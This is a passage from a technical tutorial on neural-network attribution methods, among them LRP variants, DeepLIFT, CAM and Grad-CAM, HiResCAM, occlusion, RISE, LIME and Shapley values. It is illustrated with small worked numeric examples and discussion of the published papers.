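3. The unit $h_2$ received −1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, a sum of 1. Its relevance is 4, so $x_1$ gets −4 and $x_2$ gets 8.

In total, $x_1$ contributes −1 and $x_2$ contributes 7, which add up to 6. Near this input the network computes $-x_1 + 7x_2$, so gradient times input gives the same two numbers. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, in general, the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability. The basic rule therefore gives no new information beyond gradient times input for these networks, and in deep ones it produces the same noise as the gradient.

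### Other rules, other answers

The basic rule can also produce very large contributions when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 and −9.9, the sum is only 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into contributions of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies, the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule, and later work added a gamma rule. For each rule, the table gives the share of $R_k$ that goes to unit $j$, leaving out biases, and the result for the small network. Plus and minus signs mark positive and negative parts. All five rows keep step 1 and change only steps 2 and 3.

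| Rule | Share of $R_k$ for unit $j$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}$ | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} \pm \epsilon}$ | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | $\dfrac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}$ | 1.07 | 4.93 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ | $\alpha \dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta \dfrac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
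| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ | $\dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+}$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The epsilon rule adds a term $\epsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, to keep it away from zero. This absorbs relevance where the contributions of a unit's inputs are weak or cancel each other. In the small network, $h_2$ loses half its relevance and $h_1$ loses a third, so the relevances in the map no longer add up to the score. A very large $\epsilon$ absorbs nearly all the relevance.

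The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative inputs separately, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 0$ ignores negative inputs, so a positive score yields a map with no negative values. A non-zero $\beta$ includes contradicting evidence, but it conserves relevance only at units that have inputs of both signs, since a unit with only positive inputs would pass on $\alpha$ times the relevance it received. The gamma rule boosts positive weights without discarding negative ones, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

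In the table, $x_1$ counts against the prediction, for it, or not at all, depending on the rule. No rule is simply right, because a single number can't express the effect of $x_1$. The network outputs 0 with neither input, 3 with $x_1$ alone, 8 with $x_2$ alone, and 6 with both, so $x_1$ raises the score by 3 on its own but lowers it by 2 when $x_2$ is present.

Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the upper, fully connected layers of an image classifier and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below. They argue that after many stacked convolutions it is difficult to identify an individual pixel's positive or negative effect, so it is more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions. The input pixels need a special rule because their values can be negative after rescaling.

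This advice does not always carry over to other networks and tasks. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ gives rather unselective maps for typical image classifiers, but it beat a mixture of rules on a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. The epsilon rule worked well for a convolutional text classifier. Recurrent networks and transformers need further rules for multiplication. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) compares several LRP variants on language models.

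With so many settings, people can choose the heatmap they like. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, set $\epsilon$ to 100 for one step of an older, non-neural image classifier "after visual inspection". Choosing by eye favors plausible heatmaps, and a heatmap can become more plausible by leaving out something the model used. It is better to choose the settings with a numerical test of faithfulness, if the test is sound.

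### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues wanted to justify these rules by more than how the maps look. A single Taylor decomposition of a deep network works poorly because the function is so complicated. Deep Taylor decomposition instead decomposes each unit separately, since a single unit's function is simple.

It treats the relevance of unit $k$ as the unit's output times a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. While the unit is on, this is a linear function of its inputs, so a first-order approximation is exact. One then needs a root point $\tilde{a}$, a set of inputs that just switches the unit off. The share that goes to unit $j$ is

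$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$$

Each choice of root point gives a different rule. The unit $h_1$ in the small network computes $\text{relu}(3x_1 - x_2)$ and has a relevance of 2, so $c_k = 1$.

- Setting both inputs to zero switches the unit off. The shares are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$, as under the basic rule.
- Lowering only $x_1$, the input with the positive weight, switches the unit off at $x_1 = 1/3$. The shares are $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 2$ and 0, as under the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.
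- The nearest point at which the unit is off gives 1.8 and 0.2. These shares are proportional to the squared weights, 9 and 1, and Montavon, Bach and colleagues derive a separate rule from this choice for inputs that can take any value.

The epsilon and gamma rules have root points closer to the actual input than zero is. Samek, Arras and colleagues say this is why these rules give less noisy maps, since a distant root point is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation.

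The derivation shows what each rule assumes. The rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, for example, compares the unit's inputs with a situation in which the supporting evidence is smaller and the opposing evidence is unchanged. One still has to choose a root point, just as one had to choose a rule before. The derivation also treats $c_k$ as constant, which is an approximation below the top layer. Montavon and colleagues argue only that $c_k$ depends weakly on the unit's own output, because two nested sums dilute the effect.

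Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on images that contained two handwritten digits, with a network that detected the digits 0 to 3 and ignored a distractor between 4 and 9. All the methods compared put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. The sensitivity map also marked the image border, which held no information, and a Taylor decomposition of the whole network lost much of the score. Deep Taylor maps added up to the network's output, as the theory guaranteed. This confirms the arithmetic, but the two useless maps from the start of the paper would also add up to the output.

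Smoothness is a stronger argument for working layer by layer. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, gradient times input gives the entire score to the larger input, so the whole score moves from one input to the other when $(1.01, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1.01)$. Montavon and colleagues built the function from three hidden units, one of which computes $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$. In that network, deep Taylor LRP gives the inputs roughly equal shares when their values are close, and the shares change gradually as the values move apart.

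### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also makes one backward pass, but it compares each unit's output with its output on a reference input. It first runs the network on the reference and records every unit's output. It then divides each unit's difference from its recorded value among the unit's inputs, whose contributions must add up to that difference.

In the "either" detector, written as $h = \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = 1 - h$, the reference $(0, 0)$ gives $h = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the input $(1, 1)$ gives $h = 0$ and $y = 1$. From the reference to the input, the sum inside the unit falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and the unit's output $h$ falls by 1. The ratio of the output's change to the sum's change, 0.5, replaces the derivative, which is zero at $(1, 1)$. Each word lowers the sum by 1, which lowers $h$ by 0.5 and raises $y$ by 0.5, so each word gets 0.5.

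This matches the answer from integrated gradients and takes far less computation. The two methods don't always agree, though, and DeepLIFT has the same problem of choosing a baseline. Its simplest version also assigns all of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider that misleading because both inputs matter, so they added a second version that tracks positive and negative changes separately. Integrated gradients gives the same result, but Sundararajan and colleagues saw nothing clearly wrong with it.

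### The same function, built differently

LRP and DeepLIFT use a network's internal values, so they can violate implementation invariance. For non-negative inputs, one can build the "either" detector as $1 - \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ or as $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The basic LRP rule's scores then depend on how one treats biases. Biases can take a share of the relevance, as in the formula above, or one can leave them out of the denominator so that the other inputs share all of it. Montavon and colleagues' sample code leaves them out. The table gives the scores of the two words when both are present, counting 0/0 as 0, as Bach, Binder and colleagues do.

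| Network | LRP, biases take a share | LRP, biases left out | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the network $1 - \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the hidden unit is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from a bias and LRP passes no relevance back to the words. In the other network, the hidden units output 2 and 1 and so receive relevances of 2 and −1. If biases are left out, each word gets half of each relevance, for a total of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the biases also receive a share, LRP is again the same as gradient times input. The two networks then get the same explanation, but only because the words receive zero relevance in both.

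DeepLIFT passes this test but fails others, such as giving the same contributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that both compute $\text{relu}(x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. One subtracts the 1 inside an earlier unit, and the other subtracts it at the end. For the input $(3, 1)$ and a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's simplest version gives contributions of 2 and −1 for the network with the early subtraction, and 1.5 and −0.5 for the other.

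*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows a similar problem with multiplication for rules that divide relevance equally between two factors. If a network computes a score of 24 as $(ab)c$, $c$ gets 12 and $a$ and $b$ get 6 each. If it computes the same score as $a(bc)$, $a$ gets 12 and $b$ and $c$ get 6 each.

Sundararajan and colleagues favor invariance because training can arrive at different weights for the same function depending on the random starting point, and they argue that this should not change the explanation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without invariance, the scores may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface.

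*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses an image classifier whose output depends on only one cell in a grid of pictures. Adding an extra layer left the classifier's function unchanged, but under the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, nearly all the relevance moved to cells that could not affect the output.

The small network can reproduce this effect. If we add an irrelevant third input equal to 1 and copy it with two extra hidden units whose output weights are 94 and −94, the copies cancel and the score is still 6. But the positive amounts reaching the output now total 100, so a rule that ignores negative amounts gives the irrelevant input 94% of the score. Under the basic rule, this input's contributions of 94 and −94 add up to zero. The problem therefore comes from treating positive and negative amounts differently, not from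 backward propagation itself.

Defenders of LRP reply that it explains how a network computes its output, and that two networks can compute the same function differently. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) notes that such methods depend on a network's structure by design. When structural differences are trivial, it recommends rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it, for example by merging a normalisation step with the adjacent convolution. The two "either" networks have no obvious common form.

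The reply is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer. That person should expect different explanations for different networks, and the smooth map for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ did depend on the hidden units that Montavon and colleagues chose. But someone who only wants to know which words a decision depended on has good reason to insist on invariance. Although the network with the 94s did use the third input in its computation, a reader who sees that input highlighted on a heatmap will wrongly conclude that it affected the score.

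The reply does not justify the scores of 0 and 0 for $1 - \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. In that network, the words switch off a unit that would otherwise have cancelled the bias and reduced the output to zero. This is part of the computation, but LRP misses it because it follows only what active units pass forward. Crediting the words requires knowing what the unit would have done without them, which DeepLIFT gets from its reference input.

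## Class activation maps: coarse heatmaps from a late layer

Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT trace the target score back to the pixels. Class activation maps trace it back only to a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, where the network has already reduced the image to a small grid. Applied papers often overlay these maps on a photograph or scan as soft red and yellow blobs. Little computation remains between the grid and the score, and in some networks the score divides exactly among the grid's cells.

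### Rearranging the score

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end in global average pooling. This step replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by the weights for a class and adds them up. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, $w_k^c$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias. Averaging and adding can change places, so

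$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM). Its average equals the logit minus the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, one that responds to red combs and one that responds to water:

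$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for "rooster" are 3 and −1. Both maps have an average of 2, so the network computes a logit of $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = 4$. The class activation map is

$$M = 3A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -4 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its average is also 4. This makes CAM a contribution map that satisfies conservation, with a grid of zeros as the baseline. The guarantee covers only the last step, however. The map doesn't explain how the convolutional layers arrived at the 4 in the top left cell of $A^1$, or which pixels they used.

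Because each class has its own weights, the maps can differ a lot between classes. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

### Grad-CAM

Many networks don't end in average pooling. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of theirs and train them again, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leave the network as it is and get the weights from gradients. The weight of a feature map is the average derivative of the target score with respect to its cells:

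$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a network with average pooling, every derivative in map $k$ equals $w_k^c / Z$, so before the cut-off at zero, Grad-CAM's map is the CAM map divided by $Z$. In the rooster example, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25.

The target score can be any output that has a gradient, such as the score for an answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" marked the lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked the cap.

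Outside networks with average pooling, the averaging can go wrong. Suppose a network has a single feature map and its final layer gives each cell its own weight:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is $0 + 0 + 4 + 2 = 6$, and the top left cell contributes nothing. But the average weight is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is identical to $A$ and is brightest in the top left cell. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out this problem and proposed multiplying each cell by its own derivative rather than by the average. Their method, HiResCAM, is gradient times input applied to the feature maps. Here it correctly gives 0, 0, 4 and 2. They prove that HiResCAM is exact, apart from the bias, for any network in which a single linear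 layer follows the last convolution. Common designs such as ResNet and DenseNet end in average pooling, and for them CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that the error can be large in a realistic network. They trained an image classifier with the weights from the lower nine of the last layer's 14 rows fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The classifier still labelled 66.5% of test photographs correctly, against 71.5% without the restriction. They then gave it pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. About 22% of the Grad-CAM map, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of squares), lay in the invisible part, compared with none of the HiResCAM map.

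### The cut-off at zero

Grad-CAM replaces every negative value in the map with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative values probably belong to other objects. When they skipped this step and drew boxes around the bright regions, the share of photographs in which the top guess had the wrong label or a badly placed box rose from about 60% to 75%.

That is a good reason for someone who wants to find the rooster, but the cut-off removes evidence from the explanation. In the first example, the Grad-CAM values before the cut-off are 3, −1, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the score of 4. The cut-off changes the −1 to 0, so the values add up to 5, and the water that counted against "rooster" looks the same as a cell that played no part. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map with the signs of the gradients reversed, which would show only the water. Few readers who see a single Grad-CAM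 picture will know that negative evidence has been removed.

Software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so a class with very weak support can get a map as bright as the winning class's.

### From 49 numbers to a smooth picture

A classifier for images of 224 by 224 pixels often ends in a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. A 7 by 7 map has 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels, so each number covers a square 32 pixels wide. To lay the map over the photograph, a program enlarges it and fills in the values between cell centres by interpolation. The interpolation, not the network, produces the smooth blobs, though their curved outlines look as if they follow something in the image. The squares can still remain visible, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) trace such blocks to the enlargement in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark across network designs.

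Small and thin things suffer most. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed bicycles, and they suspect the 14 by 14 grid.

A cell's value also depends on far more of the image than the square under it. The partly blinded classifier's output depends on only the top five rows of cells, so the enlarged HiResCAM map is blank over the lower 61% of the image. Yet only the bottom 24% has no effect on the score. The blank strip in between, more than a third of the picture, can change the prediction through cells higher up. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report this as a defect of HiResCAM, but any method that draws a late cell as a small square has the same problem, so even a method that divides the score exactly among cells divides it only roughly among pixels.

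Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them locate objects less well. To add detail, they also multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, which makes a cat's stripes and whiskers appear inside the highlighted region. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class, so the added detail makes the result more plausible without adding much information about why the network chose "tiger cat".

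### Finding the object is a different task

Zhou and colleagues became known for a localisation result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the ImageNet contest, a program had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They trained a network on labels alone, kept the map cells above 20% of the maximum, and drew the box around the largest connected region. Counting the best of five guesses, their error rate was 42.9%, against 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Hand-made rules for choosing among looser and tighter boxes lowered their error rate to 37.1%. Among networks trained with boxes, the older AlexNet had an error rate of 34.2%, and GoogLeNet, the design on which Zhou and colleagues built theirs, had one of 26.7%.

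In 2015 it was surprising that a network trained without any boxes could come so close to AlexNet. But the contest scores a map on how well it covers the object, regardless of what the network used to recognise it. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful map, which would highlight the tracks, would score worse than an unfaithful one that highlighted the train. Even a model that does use the object may need only part of it. Zhou and colleagues' maps for a hen and for a briard, a breed of dog, mark the head.

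In experiments by Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM was less faithful than HiResCAM but gave more plausible maps and located objects slightly better. They used two networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact and Grad-CAM is not, and compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM, in one network and 29.4% against 28.9% in the other. People who saw both maps side by side, without knowing which was which, mostly judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object.

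Selvaraju and colleagues present another case as a strength of Grad-CAM. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that the network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 40% to almost zero, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The map may well be faithful, since the logit for "boxer" could have stayed high while the one for "airliner" rose far above it. But it doesn't explain why the network labelled the photograph "airliner".

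### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. Most versions add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and pass its final vector to the classifier. To apply Grad-CAM, people arrange the patch tokens back into a grid and treat each component of their vectors as a feature map.

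If Grad-CAM is applied to a vision transformer's patch tokens after the last layer, the map is blank. The classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens can no longer affect the score and their gradients are zero. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly blank maps from the final layer for this reason.

Going back a few layers restores the gradient, but attention has already mixed information between patches many times by that point. A token that started as the top left corner may hold information about the whole picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes an extreme form of this in large, well-trained models. Some tokens from redundant patches had unusually large vectors and lost much of their local information. Classifying the whole image from just one of these tokens was much more accurate than from an ordinary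 patch token. A bright spot on empty sky could therefore mean that the model stored information about the whole image there, rather than that it used the sky.

That paper's remedy is to add spare tokens, called registers, to hold such summaries. Registers have become standard, though *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) cautions that they may not be enough in larger models. Registers also don't correspond to any place in the image, so a heatmap cannot show what passed through them.

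Researchers also haven't agreed on which vectors to use. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard vision transformer, depending on the layer, the vectors within it and how they are weighted. For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps marked the dog and others looked almost inverted. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Just 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that had adapted the method. Unless a paper states the layer, vectors and weighting it used, readers can't reproduce its map or rule out that someone picked the best-looking one.

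### BiCAM: keeping the evidence against

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, propose an adaptation called BiCAM that follows what the class token receives. In each layer, an attention head gives the class token a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is a vector computed from patch $i$ (its "value") and $a_i$ is the attention weight. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target score with respect to this sum. BiCAM gives patch $i$ the score

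$$R_i = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} a_i \, (v_i \cdot g)$$

The product is positive if what the patch supplied raises the class score and negative if it lowers it. Negative products are not set to zero. The gradient is the class token's, so it doesn't vanish in the last layer. The scores may not add up to the logit, and a patch still gets credit for information that earlier layers moved into it from elsewhere.

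Su and Luo use only the last two thirds of the layers, and they halve the numbers from which the model computes its attention weights, which makes the weights more even than the model's own. On a set of everyday photographs, these settings gave the best overlap with the objects, at 0.37, compared with 0.28 with all the layers and about 0.11 with the original attention weights. Su and Luo also tested faithfulness by blanking out patches in order of their scores to see whether high-scoring patches mattered more to the model. The chosen settings did slightly worse on this test than using all the layers (0.463 against 0.475). Even more uniform attention weights did better still (0.490), but their overlap with the objects fell to 0.21.

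The negative scores are the main appeal. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" shows the elephant in red and the zebra in blue, and the map for "zebra" reverses the colours. A Grad-CAM map would leave the other animal blank in both cases. A negative score describes the effect of a tiny change in the patch's direction, not the effect of the patch's absence, so Su and Luo warn against concluding that the elephant score would rise if the zebra were not there.

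## Removal: what happens when part of the input is taken away

To find out how the zebra in BiCAM's example affected the elephant score, one can take the zebra out of the picture and run the model again. If $x_{\setminus S}$ stands for the input without some part $S$, the removal effect of that part is

$$R_S = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

A positive effect means the score falls when the part is removed. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any model architecture, including commercial models whose weights are secret. It takes much longer than computing a gradient, because every removal requires another run of the model.

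Most models can't run on an incomplete input. An image classifier expects a number for every pixel, so removing a pixel means overwriting it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods are variations on this procedure. They differ in how they remove parts of the input, which output they measure and how they turn the results into scores. Some overwrite pixels with black or grey, some blur them, and others replace them with values from other images or content from an image generator.

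### Grey squares and missing words

Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square across photographs to test whether a network recognises the object or just its surroundings, and recorded the top label at each position. When the square covered the Pomeranian's face but left the ball visible, the top label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the score depended most on the wheel, so activity inside a network can be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on.

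For text, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time from film reviews. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label for the full sentence and $p_{\setminus i}$ the probability without word $i$, their scores correspond to

$$I_i = \frac{\log p - \log p_{\setminus i}}{-\log p}$$

The word "masterpiece" scored 104 in their most accurate model. A fall in probability from 99% to 35% would give that score, while a fall from 60% to 20% would give only about 2. The score depends heavily on how confident the model was before the word was removed.

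Erasing a word can also raise the probability of the correct label. One review calls a film flat but praises a "revelatory" performance, and "revelatory" scored −0.90. Erasing a word with that score could, for example, raise the probability from 10% to 79%. Other misleading words were "skip", in a review that urges people to skip work to see the film, and "bonehead", in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Because the formula uses the correct label, it is good for finding words that lead to errors. Explaining why the model chose a wrong label would require measuring the probability of that label instead.

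Single removal gives different scores for the two word detectors. When both words are present, deleting either one lowers the output of "both" from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1. Deleting either one leaves the output of "either" at 1, so each word scores 0. The complaint filter's heatmap is blank, as it was for the gradient, because the remaining word is enough to keep the output the same. A photograph of two roosters could have the same problem, since removing one rooster leaves the other.

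### Filling the gap with something likely

A grey square is itself something the network can respond to. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace a patch with pixels that could plausibly have been there, and average over several such fillings. Their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates the probability of class $c$ without patch $w$ as

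$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}) = \sum_{x'_w} p(x'_w \mid x_{\setminus w})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}, x'_w)$$

The first factor is the probability of a filling given the rest of the image, and the second is the classifier's output with that filling. The patch's score is the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. If the probability falls from 90% to 50%, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the score is 3.2.

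For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced each patch of 10 by 10 pixels with ten different fillings, drawn from a normal distribution conditioned on a two-pixel-wide frame around the patch. They did this at every position and gave each pixel the average score of the patches that covered it. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions, so its map requires more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. One map took between 20 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

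The patch size is a compromise. Replacing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, which surprised the researchers, but they found the signs in such maps hard to interpret. Very large patches made the maps blurry.

They also compared maps of the logit with maps of the probability. For a photograph of an elephant, the top three labels were different kinds of elephant, and their logit maps looked alike because the same features supported all three. The probability maps differed and showed that the ears were decisive. The logit is usually the better target score, but the probability map is more useful for seeing why the network chose one kind of elephant over another.

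Zintgraf and colleagues' medical example used brain scans of 100 people with HIV and 70 healthy people. The scans measure a tissue property that tends to decrease where there is microscopic damage. A logistic regression classifier, trained on equal numbers from both groups, was right 69.3% of the time. The researchers replaced small cubes of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and coloured the regions that counted for or against "HIV" in each patient.

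Neuroscientists often plot the classifier's weights instead, but that plot is the same for every patient, and here it was also noisier. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so a cube's score is roughly its weights times the difference between its voxels and the values expected from the surrounding tissue. These differences vary from patient to patient, so the maps do too. The researchers claimed no medical validity for the maps, which was sensible because the classifier gets three in ten people wrong.

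### Random combinations

Removing parts together can reveal what single removals miss. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of an image thousands of times. A pixel's score is the average output over all the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$R_p = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M_p = 1\big]$$

Here $x \odot M$ is the image multiplied by the mask, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells each stay visible with probability one half. Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. There are about 563 trillion possible 7 by 7 grids, and they sample 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network. Small samples leave some noise in the background of the maps.

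In one photograph of a flock of sheep, the network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

In RISE, an irrelevant pixel or word scores the model's average output rather than zero, so scores have to be read relative to that average. Suppose we apply RISE to the word detectors and keep each word with a probability of one half. For "either", the output is always 1 when one of the two words is present, so each word scores 1. For "both", the output is 1 only if the other word is also present, so each word scores 0.5. An irrelevant third word would score 0.75 for "either" and 0.25 for "both". The two relevant words score 0.25 above that level for each detector, so the two maps are identical once the colours are rescaled.

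### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also remove random combinations, but they then fit a surrogate to the results. Their method, LIME, describes each partial input by a list $z$ of ones and zeros, which records the words that are present or the image segments that aren't greyed out. It looks for a linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

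The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for partial inputs that are closer to the original, measured by a distance $D$. The slopes of $g$ are the heatmap's scores. LIME first selects a limited number of words or segments, for example ten, to keep the explanation short.

With 5,000 samples, LIME explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of segments could explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image. They also warn that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits.

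The word detectors show what such a report would contain. If the four combinations of words have equal weights and the surrogate has a constant term, the slope for a word is the average output with it minus the average output without it. This is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for "either" and $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for "both". Both surrogates miss each of the four outputs by 0.25, so they fit equally well. They differ only in the constant, which is 0.25 for "either" and −0.25 for "both", and a heatmap doesn't show the constant.

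Unequal weights change the slopes. If each missing word halves an input's weight, the slopes are 0.33 for "either" and 0.67 for "both". The more weight the original input and its nearest neighbours receive, the closer LIME's scores are to those from single removal. What the scores mean therefore depends partly on the width $\sigma$, so two LIME maps made with different widths are hard to compare.

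### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a heatmap, the idea is to start from an empty input, add the words one by one in a random order, and give each word the average increase in the score at the moment it arrives. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

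$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so they satisfy conservation.

Two words can be added in two orders. The first word added raises the output of the "either" detector to 1, and the second does the same for the "both" detector. Each word comes first in one order and second in the other, so every value is 0.5. The small network used to illustrate LRP outputs 0 with neither input, 3 with $x_1$ alone, 8 with $x_2$ alone and 6 with both. Its values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 5.5 for $x_2$. The value for $x_1$ is the average of 3, its effect when added first, and −2, its effect when added after $x_2$.

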